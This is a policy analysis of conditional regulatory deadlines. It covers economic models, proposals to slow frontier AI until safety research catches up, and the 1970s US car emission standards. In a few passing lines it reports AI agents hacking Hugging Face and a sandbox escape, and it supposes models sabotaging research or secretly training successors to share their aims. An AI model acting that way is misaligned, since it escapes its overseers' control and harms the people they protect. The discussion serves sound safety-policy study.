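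An exemption often depends on whether anyone in the industry has the technology, so one firm's success can disqualify the others. Suppose two firms face the deadline in the one-firm example. The regulator grants relief with probability 0.7 if neither has the technology, but refuses it once either succeeds. If only one succeeds, the other loses 100, and the successful firm gains 20 by taking over some of its customers. The table shows each firm's expected loss.

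| | Rival does no research | Rival does research |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does no research | 30 | 72 |
| Firm does research | 22 | 46 |

Each firm expects to lose less by doing research, whatever its rival does, so both invest, and there is an 84% chance that at least one succeeds. But each then expects to lose 46, compared with 30 if neither had tried. Agreeing not to do research would save them 16 each, so a regulator should watch for collusion of the kind US car makers were accused of before their 1969 consent decree. Without the 20 that the winner gains, a firm that did research alone would expect to lose 34, more than the 30 it would lose if neither tried. Both firms could then do no research even without an agreement, as long as each expected the other to do none.

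Joint research gives firms a legitimate reason to meet and a possible way to slow each other down. Puller argues that joint research need not suppress innovation if members can also work independently. US car makers and oil companies set up a joint project on cleaner petrol in October 1989, but some members, including Unocal and ARCO, continued their own research. A regulator that allows AI developers to pool safety research could require that they remain free to do their own.

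A leader can influence the rule, as Unocal did in California. It applied for a patent on cleaner petrol in December 1990 and presented its research to the state's air regulator the following June, without mentioning the application. In November 1991 the state adopted a standard that overlapped with important parts of the patent. Courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed it. A firm that says a technology is ready can therefore be as self-interested as rivals that say it isn't. A regulator making a feasibility finding should ask who owns the technology and what others will have to pay for it.

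DuPont's case turned out better for the public. The company spent more than $400 million developing substitutes for CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, and supported international limits on CFCs. Some analysts believe it wanted to hurt smaller producers that had no substitutes. If so, its desire to harm competitors helped environmental policy.

An outside supplier has no regulated product to protect, so it gains nothing from a delay. Suppose a supplier attempts the same research, at a cost of 10, and the regulator refuses all exemptions if the research succeeds. Each of the two firms would then pay up to 80 for the technology, because installing it would cost another 20 and going without it would cost 100. The supplier's expected sales would be up to 96. But if exemptions remained 70% likely even after the research succeeded, each firm would pay at most 10,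 and the supplier's expected sales would fall to 12.

Whether outsiders enter the market thus depends heavily on how quickly a regulator ends exemptions once an outsider's product works. It also depends on whether the outsider can prove that the product works, which may require access to a developer's model. If only the regulated firms can produce that evidence, outsiders may never be able to show that the exemptions are no longer justified.

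### Models written with AI in view

A developer of advanced AI may learn how dangerous its technology is before the regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, model a developer that learns this privately as it works. Given the same beliefs about the danger, the developer wants to take development at least as far as the regulator would, perhaps because other people would bear some of the harm. Development cannot be reversed, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will discover, or when. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives the regulator the best worst-case result.

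The model's solution is a fixed fee for starting development, no extra charge for continuing, and a hard limit on how far development may go. Since the fee doesn't grow, it doesn't distort the developer's decision about when to stop. If bad news persuades the developer to stop before the limit, the regulator would want it to stop too. The limit is needed because a long period without accidents may gradually make the developer confident enough to continue, but not confident enough to satisfy the regulator. Without a limit, losses in the worst case can be unlimited.

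Koh and Sanguanmoo call such rules deadline mechanisms, although they limit the amount of development rather than set a calendar date. If the regulator also learns over time, it should move the limit, but only when its own beliefs about safety change. This is a good argument for giving regulators their own experts, and against extending a deadline just because a developer privately feels reassured.

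However, the model does not show when to grant a waiver. The only research it includes is on the risky technology itself, so the developer cannot earn more time by building a safeguard. It also assumes that the regulator will enforce its limit, which Kleit doubts, as do Gersbach and Glazer.

A different approach is to keep AI out of the most sensitive sectors until society knows more. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study an economy in which every sector can switch to a faster-growing technology that may turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some sectors that have switched cannot go back. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss depends on how likely a disaster still is, how likely the sector is to be unable to switch back, and how much damage it would then do.

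In their example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology would then be stuck with it, and would suffer damage of between one and five times their output. By the model's formula, the chance of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40, so the best path for adoption starts slowly and accelerates. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth calls for more caution because the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future.

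Private firms switch to a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it may cause. A tax tailored to each sector could correct this, but would need very detailed information. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler rule can still improve on no regulation by barring the sectors with the greatest potential for damage from using the technology until a set date and leaving the rest free. The EU's delay did nearly the opposite, since it left sensitive uses open during the wait.

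The date in this model depends only on the passage of time. Society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, and nobody can invest in making it safer, so a firm cannot earn an earlier start and an effort condition would have no purpose. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse. A control technology might do that, so the model provides a reason to wait but offers little guidance on what firms should do in the meantime.

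Which firm bears the legal duty also matters. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. Each can invest in making the system safer, and they agree beforehand how to share the revenue. Because customers value safety, both firms invest in some even when no law requires it.

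A numerical example shows how a safety requirement can make a product less safe. Suppose that revenue is ten times the product's final level of safety, the developer and the specialist split it equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds 2.5, so the product reaches 5 and each earns a profit of 18.75. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to ensure that the product reaches 4.5. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must then supply the whole 4.5 and still earns a profit of 2.25. The developer's profit rises to 22.5, while the product's safety falls from 5 to 4.5.

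A joint requirement works much better. If the developer must supply at least 3 and the finished product must reach 6, safety improves and both firms earn 21. Each had been investing too little because it paid the full cost of its own work but received only half of the extra revenue. Under the rule, each firm can count on the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues give a numerical example with three specialists in which a weak rule on the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three fields.

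The model assumes strict penalties and safety that firms can buy with certainty, so it contains no research, deadline or waiver. But it still shows how exempting one firm can affect another. If the regulator excused the developer from the joint requirement, the product would still have to reach a safety level of 6, but the developer would add only about 0.5, just enough to keep the specialist in business. The specialist would earn almost nothing and would have a strong case for its own relief. If the regulator then gave the specialist an interim standard of 4.5, the product would again be less safe than without regulation.

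## Proposals to hold back frontier AI until safety research catches up

The strictest proposals for frontier AI would stop developers from building more capable systems until researchers know how to make them safe. Others would slow development, or pay companies to do more safety research without slowing it. Supporters of these proposals disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs and whether a rival would overtake a developer that waits for it.

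### A ban until safety is shown

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Earlier that year, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, had proposed enforcing such a limit by capping the computing power that companies may use to train and run a model. Companies could still build narrower tools below the cap.

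The best argument for a ban is that people who lose control of a system more capable than themselves may be unable to correct the mistake and learn from it, as engineers usually do after a failure. A ban also spares the regulator from guessing which safety method will work, because developers have to make the case that their systems are safe.

The 2025 statement's condition for lifting the ban is much weaker than the one in California's bar on nuclear plants, which names a commission that must make the finding. The statement does not specify who would declare a scientific consensus or measure public support, so a few determined sceptics could block a consensus for decades, or an impatient government could announce one early. Some safety problems may also appear only in systems that the ban forbids.

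### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he became more convinced of this because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He warned that more capable agents that behaved this way could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

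He argues for delay because he thinks researchers can learn a lot from existing models, which he called "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, a year gained now is worth much more than a year would have been in 2020, when researchers had little to study. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

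Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access to check its training and safeguards. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek a wider agreement that includes China.

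Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. OpenAI argues in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments, not any one laboratory, should decide the pace of AI.

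In November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes them as the minimum Amodei would accept in a law. Amodei also rejects the idea that AI has a fixed chance of ending in disaster, arguing that the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models.

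### Four ways to slow a developer

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives regulators four more specific options. The group published them in August 2026 as tentative ideas after about a week's work. The paper would start strict limits roughly when AI can fully automate software engineering, which the group members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030.

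The simplest option is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models, leaving none for training new ones. A government could order this with little preparation, and the project describes it as a stopgap. During the pause, companies could still prepare data for later training and find ways to run models more cheaply.

Another option is to set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the company would check the shares. The government would measure the capabilities of the best models and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

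A third option would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow development most when models are improving fastest. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its aims. The project advises governments to choose this restriction or the minimum shares, but not both.

The fourth option is a cap on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Several outside assessors would estimate the risk of each company's planned work, and the work could continue only if a weighted average of their estimates was within the cap. The project prefers this option if governments can do it well, because it rewards anything that makes a company safer. A developer could comply by slowing down, choosing a design that is easier to monitor, or withdrawing a model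 that had misbehaved.

A 1% monthly risk is far higher than other industries accept. The project notes that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. Aviation regulators can also test parts and count accidents, whereas AI assessors would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The outside risk report that the project cites as a precedent contains no numerical estimates. Companies would press assessors for favourable figures, and a government could use the assessors' subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. A cap on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to do research that would help only years later.

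Even within the project, some think these options would not buy enough time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed set on racing, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. In the essay Lifland was answering, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

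### Waiting to regulate until the tools work

In a 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, Amodei had argued against requiring companies to use immature safety tools. Researchers hoped eventually to examine models for hidden aims, but their methods were so undeveloped that lawmakers could not yet say what a company should do with them. Amodei preferred to have companies disclose their safety practices, and to use export controls on chips to preserve a lead that could give the research more time.

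This is a sound objection to mandating a particular method. A law that required today's scans might produce reports that reveal little, and companies might keep using the approved method after a better one appeared. But the objection doesn't justify letting companies release models that nobody can inspect. A regulator can limit releases without prescribing a method, which is roughly what Amodei's 2026 proposals do.

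*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) offers a broader argument for patience. It proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation in the short term and use the time to hire experts and gather information, so that they can regulate competently if the need becomes clear. But a government might not recognise the need early enough, and officials with the expertise still need the legal power to act.

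### Paying for safety research

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes rewards instead of restrictions. The law professor argues that mandates have little political support in the US and that nobody yet knows enough about AI safety to write good ones. As he puts it, "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI." He sees rewards as a way to develop practices that later laws could require, and he suggests several:

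- Tax credits for safety research, modelled on US credits for drugs against rare diseases.
- Tax reductions for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate, perhaps 10% of what they spend on tokens. Foreign developers that want US customers would have a reason to qualify too.
- Preference in government purchasing, faster security clearance and access to government data for companies that lead on safety.
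- Patents on safety methods that oblige the owner to license them to everyone at modest rates.
- Public rankings and a presidential medal, on the condition that winners publish some of their methods.

Large developers already have money, so Arbel wants the credit to change how they allocate it. He cites OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of the compute it had secured but gave the team only 1% to 2%. Compulsory licensing addresses a different problem, which is that innovations leak to rivals in Puller's model. The inventor would earn a royalty while others adopt the method.

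The main difficulty is deciding what counts as safety research. Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise simply because models become more capable. He replies that companies already have every reason to improve capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy to that work. But a company could claim the credit without an elaborate scheme, for work it would have done anyway, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably. The public would then pay without getting any extra research.

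Purchasing and certification avoid part of this problem because they reward a result, but they need a trustworthy test for it. They also do nothing to slow a developer whose models are becoming dangerous faster than safety research progresses. Rewards are therefore useful alongside a restriction, but would not replace one well if the danger is near.

### When each restriction would end

| Restriction | What would end or relax it | Who would decide |
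|---|---|---|
| Ban in the 2025 statement | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Nobody named |
| Amodei's slower pace | Enough progress in alignment, which he hopes a year or two would bring | Companies and democratic governments, with evaluators checking |
| Lifland's pause | An international deal, or clear evidence that China will race regardless | The US government |
| Pause, AI Futures Project | A better scheme that lets training resume | The US government |
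| Minimum shares of compute | Adjustments based on measured capabilities | The US government, with auditors |
| Older models for AI research | Nine months after each model finishes training | Automatic, with auditors checking |
| Monthly risk cap | An assessed risk below the cap | Outside assessors, under a limit set by government |

Only the rule on older models has a date, which applies separately to each model. For the US options, the AI Futures Project treats foreign competition as the practical limit on how long restrictions last, since the government could let companies speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Restrictions could then ease before the safety research was ready.

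The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, would test each frontier model before release. A developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, and CAISI could not block a release even after finishing its tests. The requirement's effect would therefore depend heavily on how many staff CAISI had. Barring release until CAISI finished would protect the public better, but it would let an understaffed agency stop development without finding a danger.

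### An economic test of the pacing options

Each proposal to delay frontier AI depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) builds a model around this unknown. A developer divides a growing supply of compute among customers, capabilities research, and safety research, and the regulator is unsure how well the safety research works. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator was instead unsure how dangerous the technology was.

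The regulator makes two promises:

- A risk ceiling limits the hazard in every month, meaning the rate at which catastrophe would strike if it had not done so already. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.
- A development deadline limits how late any milestone in AI development may arrive, compared with development at full speed.

Gan's deadline limits how long the regulator may hold a company back, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the company. It is not a date by which the company must comply. Gan sets the limit at 12 months because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped.

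Safety knowledge is what researchers have learned about aligning, inspecting and testing models. Gan measures it by the protection it gives:

hazard = unprotected hazard × e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Safety productivity determines how quickly S grows. At what Gan calls the fitted productivity, a month of research using the usual 5% of compute reduces the hazard of every later model by 8.3%.

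The scenario begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Three quarters of that risk falls in the last three months, when the models are most capable.

### How much research the two promises need

Gan first works out the least time in which anyone could make the final model safe enough.

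1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard is 2.82 a month. This is a rate rather than a probability, and at that rate catastrophe would be about 94% likely within a month.
2. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so safety knowledge must make the hazard about 57 times smaller. That takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. At the fitted productivity, with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months. Before rounding, the total comes to 17.2 months.
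4. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the 18 months at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay.
5. Productivity must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value.

If productivity might be lower than this, no rule can guarantee that both promises will be kept. Pausing earlier or later makes no difference, because the calculation already assumes the fastest possible learning for the whole 30 months. To guarantee both, the regulator would have to be sure that a month of ordinary safety research removes at least about 4.8% of later hazard.

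The same arithmetic helps to explain the dispute between Amodei and Lifland, which depends partly on a productivity figure that neither of them has. At the fitted productivity, 17 months of concentrated work could be enough, which is close to Amodei's hope for a year or two. At a quarter of that productivity, it would take 69 months, almost six years, and Lifland's call for a long international slowdown would make more sense.

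### Learning first, then developing

The 0.57 limit is too generous because a developer that spent all its compute on safety would never build the next model. Gan therefore looks for a plan that includes both safety research and model development, and calls it learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its compute into safety research and leaves its models unchanged. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year later.

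The second stage takes a smaller share of the developer's compute because compute doubles every six months in the scenario. After a year the developer has four times as much, so it can repeat the original path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. The remaining 87.5% goes to safety research. Customers get nothing until development finishes in month 30.

This plan keeps both promises if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither found a plan that works nor shown that none exists. At 0.69, the plan's risk of catastrophe is 8%. Going at full speed has a 75% risk at the fitted productivity and over 93% at half that productivity, so comparing 8% with 75% if anything understates the plan's benefit.

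Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Because services are worth much more at the end of the period than at the start, this loss is nearly twice the value of everything customers would have received in the first two years at full speed.

If a regulator had enough evidence to rule out productivity below the fitted value, the cheapest plan of this kind would need only 7.5 months of learning. About 39% of compute would still go to customers during development, and the five-year loss would fall to 4.1%. But a regulator that used the evidence only to save money would give up some safety, because this plan only just meets the ceiling. At the fitted productivity, it leaves an 8% risk, compared with 2% after a full year of learning.

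### Fixed shares compared with a risk ceiling

Rules that fix the shares of compute determine when each milestone arrives, and the level of risk then depends on safety productivity. A ceiling fixes the monthly hazard, so the delay depends on productivity. If productivity were half the fitted value, Gan's ceiling would cause 25 months of delay instead of 12.

Gan adjusts each rule to cause a 12-month delay, except for a safety quota that takes compute only from customers and causes no delay. The table shows how many percentage points each rule adds to or subtracts from a 75% risk of catastrophe.

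| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | No useful safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Pause, with freed compute going to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| Pause, with all compute going to customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Older models for AI research | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | +24.5 | Development never finishes |
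| Safety quota taken from customers | −29.1 | −7.4 | 0 |

Slowing down can make things worse because, in Gan's account, part of the danger comes from operating a dangerous model and grows with every month it runs. The rest comes from each advance to a more capable model, however fast it happens. Delay adds months of operation, so it helps only if the developer learns enough in the meantime. The ceiling and the rule on older models add most of their delay near the end, when each month of operation is most dangerous.

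The ceiling has little benefit at the fitted productivity because of how the developer complies in this comparison. The developer carries on normally until it nears the ceiling in month 13, then slows down and moves the freed compute to safety, and the risk stays at 64.5%. If it instead uses learn-then-replay, it meets the same ceiling with the same year of delay, and the risk falls to 2%. A cap on monthly risk therefore protects much better if the developer must also do the research early. On its own, even a perfectly enforced ceiling at this level would guarantee only that the total risk over 30 months stayed below about 77%.

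The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down is most valuable late, when more capable models can help with alignment. Gan's results support this only under some assumptions. If safety research can triple its output as models improve, the ceiling reduces risk by 65 points, slightly more than minimum shares do. For a single 12-month pause followed by a replay, the best time to start is still the beginning, unless early knowledge also fades. If half of that knowledge is lost by the end, the best time to start is month 9, but waiting until then improves the result by only about three points.

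Pauses reduce risk in the last column even though nobody learns anything, because compute keeps growing during the wait and the developer then passes through the dangerous late stages faster. This result deserves little weight because it assumes that rushing through those stages doesn't make each advance more dangerous. The AI Futures Project worries about such a rush when an international agreement ends, and Gan accepts that the result could reverse if hazard rises faster than speed.

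### How far to trust the numbers

The figures come from judgments that the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example". The project supposed that a good system of risk assessment might cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that system as a one-year pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce the same drop. The 0.57 is a fraction of this fitted productivity, which is an educated guess and not based on laboratory measurement.

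Gan also set the ceiling at the level that uses up exactly one year of delay at the fitted productivity. The factor of 57 therefore partly reflects this choice and is not an independent judgement of what is safe. The limit stays at 0.57 when Gan repeats the exercise with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion. With a full-speed risk of 25% and the original ceiling, Gan's formula would give a limit of about 0.35.

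The results depend even more on whether lessons from today's models still apply to stronger ones. If half of the early knowledge no longer applies, learn-then-replay needs about 1.07 times the fitted productivity, so it fails at the fitted value. OpenAI's second sandbox escape is some reason for concern, but it was a failure of containment rather than alignment, and one case is weak evidence of how quickly knowledge in general goes out of date.

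The best plan in the model would also be hard to finance. The developer would serve no customers for 30 months while its compute grew 32-fold. Gan assumes that compute grows at this rate under any rule, but investors might not fund the growth if the developer has no revenue. If compute grew more slowly, the replay would take a larger share of it and leave less for safety. A government could fund the work, though none of the proposals above includes spending on that scale.

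As Gan concludes, evidence about the productivity of safety research would be the most useful thing a regulator could obtain. Researchers could measure how much a given programme reduces deception or escape attempts, and whether the improvement survives in the next model. They could not directly measure its effect on the risk of catastrophe, so someone would still have to judge that from the measured results. Amodei's claim that current models have made safety research more productive may well be true, but it doesn't give the regulator a minimum level of productivity to plan around.

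Any research quota also depends on telling safety research apart from capability research. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to involve both, and companies know far more than their auditors about which purpose a project serves. Suppose a company under Gan's minimum shares must use 25% of its compute for safety and may use 7.7% for capabilities, but half of the safety work actually makes its models more capable. By Gan's formulas, development would then take about 23 months instead of 30, so the rule would achieve less than half of the intended delay. The company would also gain safety knowledge about a fifth more slowly.

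The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The project would start with a quota of about 5%, small enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise the quota once the rules worked. But companies may keep their newest models and methods out of experiments they have to publish, in which case outsiders would learn least from the safety research about the systems that worry them most.

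## The 1975 US car emission standards and their one-year suspension

In 1970 Congress ordered car makers to cut two exhaust pollutants by 90% within five years, although nobody had yet shown that the necessary equipment would last the life of a car. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone the deadline once, by a year, if it made four findings. The car makers got the extra year. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975 anyway, but the full limits did not take effect until the early 1980s. The case left an unusually complete record, for a conditional deadline, of what firms could do and what they told the regulator and each other.

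### California's two-device trigger

California had earlier waited for the technology to be ready before requiring it. Miller and Solomon (2009), in *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*, describe a 1960s state rule under which car makers had to fit pollution controls to new cars only once officials had certified two devices as effective, durable and reasonably priced. The state wanted two because a single approved device would have given its maker a monopoly.

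A car maker with a working device therefore had a reason not to disclose it, as gun makers later did under New Jersey's handgun law. Pollution controls cost money and didn't benefit the driver, and as long as no company asked for a certificate, none had to pay for them.

A confidential Justice Department memorandum, based on testimony and company papers that prosecutors collected for a grand jury, describes how the car makers coordinated. It appears in *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), a Senate Committee on Public Works volume of hearings and documents. Under a 1955 agreement, the companies shared pollution-control patents royalty-free, so none could gain much by inventing something first. According to the memorandum, they also agreed to introduce devices on the same date and not to compete for publicity.

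On 10 March 1964, the day before a meeting of the state board that certified devices, the industry's trade association announced that carmakers aimed to meet California's exhaust standard with their 1967 models. In a technical paper two years earlier, General Motors (GM) had described a suitable system, which pumps air into the exhaust to burn off pollutants. Ford's management told its staff to be ready for the 1966 models, while an internal document recommended that "the 1967 goal remain our public posture". Chrysler was already supplying Los Angeles County with cars that met a similar standard through engine adjustments, and delivered about a thousand in all.

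Independent manufacturers upset this plan in June, when the board certified four of their exhaust devices. The certification made controls compulsory on 1966 models. In August the car makers announced that they could meet the earlier date after all, using systems of their own. They never used any of the four certified devices. Miller and Solomon report that many of the independent developers then left the field, saying that California's process was too unreliable to justify the investment.

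The certified devices may not have been very good. A member of the board testified that the board had been dissatisfied with them and that the car makers' own systems worked better, but he said that approving the outsiders' devices forced the industry to act. In effect, the board used its certificates as a threat. This tactic is hard to repeat, because suppliers who win approval but no sales have little reason to submit another device.

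The memorandum gives only the prosecution's side of a case that never went to trial, but it does not accept every allegation. It concludes that the evidence for a boycott of the outside devices was too weak, and that a supplier's sales figures did not support a rumour that GM had paid the supplier to slow its research. However, the car makers brought their date forward by a year within two months of the board's decision, which suggests that the trigger had delayed them more than the engineering had.

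### The 1969 consent decree

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest US car makers and their trade association for conspiring to delay pollution controls. The defendants settled in October without admitting anything. The resulting consent decree, a court order that both sides accept, ended the patent-sharing agreement and barred the companies from agreeing to delay pollution-control devices or to limit publicity about them.

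The decree also barred the companies from exchanging confidential information about their applied work on controls. They could no longer file a joint statement about whether or when they could meet a standard without the regulator's written authorisation. Each company now had to answer separately, so a regulator could compare their answers. Yao's model of a united industry therefore fits the years before the decree better than those after it.

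Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art*, a historical study of the EPA's work in the 1970s, that the decree created an "information vacuum" in which nobody knew how far the technology had advanced. The decree still let companies exchange basic research and the results of tests on advanced prototypes. They could also use anything a rival had disclosed publicly, including at meetings called by a regulator, so the EPA's hearings gave them a lawful way to find out what their competitors had achieved.

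### A fixed date with one way out

Federal law had followed a path similar to California's. Until 1970 it tied emission limits to what was technically feasible. In 1967 the responsible cabinet secretary told Congress that the technology "has tended to meander along" until regulation pushed it forward. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor of the 1970 Clean Air Act, wanted Congress to base the limits on what public health required, even if that meant asking industry for what seemed impossible.

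The Act required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide (CO) and hydrocarbons (HC) than the 1970 standards allowed. Hydrocarbons are mostly unburnt fuel, which helps form smog. In June 1971 the EPA set the limits at 0.41 grams of HC and 3.4 grams of CO per mile, which a car had to meet for 50,000 miles. A car without emission controls emitted about 8.7 grams of HC and 87 grams of CO per mile.

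From January 1972 a manufacturer could ask for a one-year suspension, and the EPA had 60 days to decide. It could grant the request only if it found that:

- a suspension was essential to the public interest, or to public health and welfare;
- the industry had made every good-faith effort to meet the standards;
- the applicant had shown that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough;
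- neither the continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information indicated that the technology was available.

If the EPA granted a suspension, it also had to set an interim standard requiring the greatest reduction that available technology could achieve, taking cost into account. On paper, a company that neither met the limits nor got a suspension could not sell its cars. The D.C. Circuit thought the government would never use this power to shut down the industry, because about one American job in seven depended on car production. Muskie had told the Senate that he expected Congress to act before that happened. The car makers could therefore hope for help from Congress even if the EPA refused a suspension.

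### The refusal of May 1972

Volvo, Ford, GM, Chrysler and International Harvester applied for the one-year suspension in the spring of 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused them all on 12 May.

The EPA had data from about 500 test vehicles. Only one had met both limits, and no car with a complete 1975 control system had yet run for 50,000 miles. The agency therefore had to predict how the cars would perform, and it started from a simple formula:

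emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

It also adjusted the data for lead in the fuel, differences between prototypes and production cars, and one catalyst replacement during the car's life.

The prediction depended heavily on the deterioration factor. The EPA used an average of 0.80 for Ford's hydrocarbons, which implies that a car gets cleaner as it ages. The Academy had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would give 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles, well within the limit of 0.41. The Academy's factor would give 0.75, nearly twice the limit.

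The EPA's case against GM was even weaker. GM had concentrated on a different kind of catalyst from the one the agency considered best, so the agency took a GM car's raw exhaust figures and calculated how converters tested mainly on Fords would change them. Its predictions for the three largest companies rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car. The EPA did not publish this method until late July, so the companies had no chance to challenge it at the hearings.

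In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the EPA's refusal to suspend the standards back to the agency. The court was more worried about a wrong refusal than a wrong suspension. The EPA had not explained why emissions should fall as cars aged, or estimated how far its predictions might be wrong. The judges accepted that buyers might have fewer models to choose from in 1975, but they wanted the EPA to determine whether the industry could make enough compliant cars to meet basic demand.

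Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning. He did not think judges knew enough to assess the EPA's statistics, and would have required the agency to let the companies question its methods before it decided. The second round of hearings came close to this. In March 1973 the EPA sent the manufacturers its proposed method, met their staff to discuss it, and changed or dropped many of the disputed features. Bazelon's approach was better for a feasibility finding, because a court can notice that a figure of 0.80 is unexplained, but rival engineers are needed to work out what the figure should be.

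### Better evidence in 1973

By then the evidence had improved greatly. Six cars from GM's latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles, after which three met the 1975 limits and two came close. The EPA now assessed each family of engines separately and ran 250,000 calculations to allow for variation between cars and between tests. It counted a model as able to pass only if it was 95% confident that the model would.

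| Manufacturer | Minimum share of 1975 sales that the EPA expected to meet the full limits |
|---|---|
| General Motors | 93% |
| Ford | 55% |
| American Motors | 26% |
| International Harvester | 26% |
| Chrysler | 0% |
| Industry as a whole | 66% |

In February the court worried that late relief would hurt Ford, which seemed to have the technological lead. Two months later the EPA's figures put GM well ahead. Some of the change may be due to the new method rather than progress, but it shows how quickly a regulator's view of which company is leading can become outdated.

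Ruckelshaus did not think that 66% would satisfy basic demand. He still believed that existing technology could probably pass the certification tests, which the companies would run on prototypes. He worried more about mass production. If every conventional car needed a catalyst, the industry would have to make more than ten million catalysts in the first year, with almost no experience making them. It had also skipped its usual practice of introducing a new part on a few models first. GM warned that serious problems were very likely, although it admitted it could not foresee most of them.

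Ruckelshaus wrote that he might well have discounted this warning if it had come only from the car makers, since they wanted the delay. But two suppliers of catalysts or their parts, Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, gave similar warnings, even though a delay would cost them sales. Other suppliers were more confident about their own factories, but none denied that the overall process might run into trouble. Weighing testimony by what the witness stands to gain is a sound approach to any feasibility finding, but it requires witnesses with different interests.

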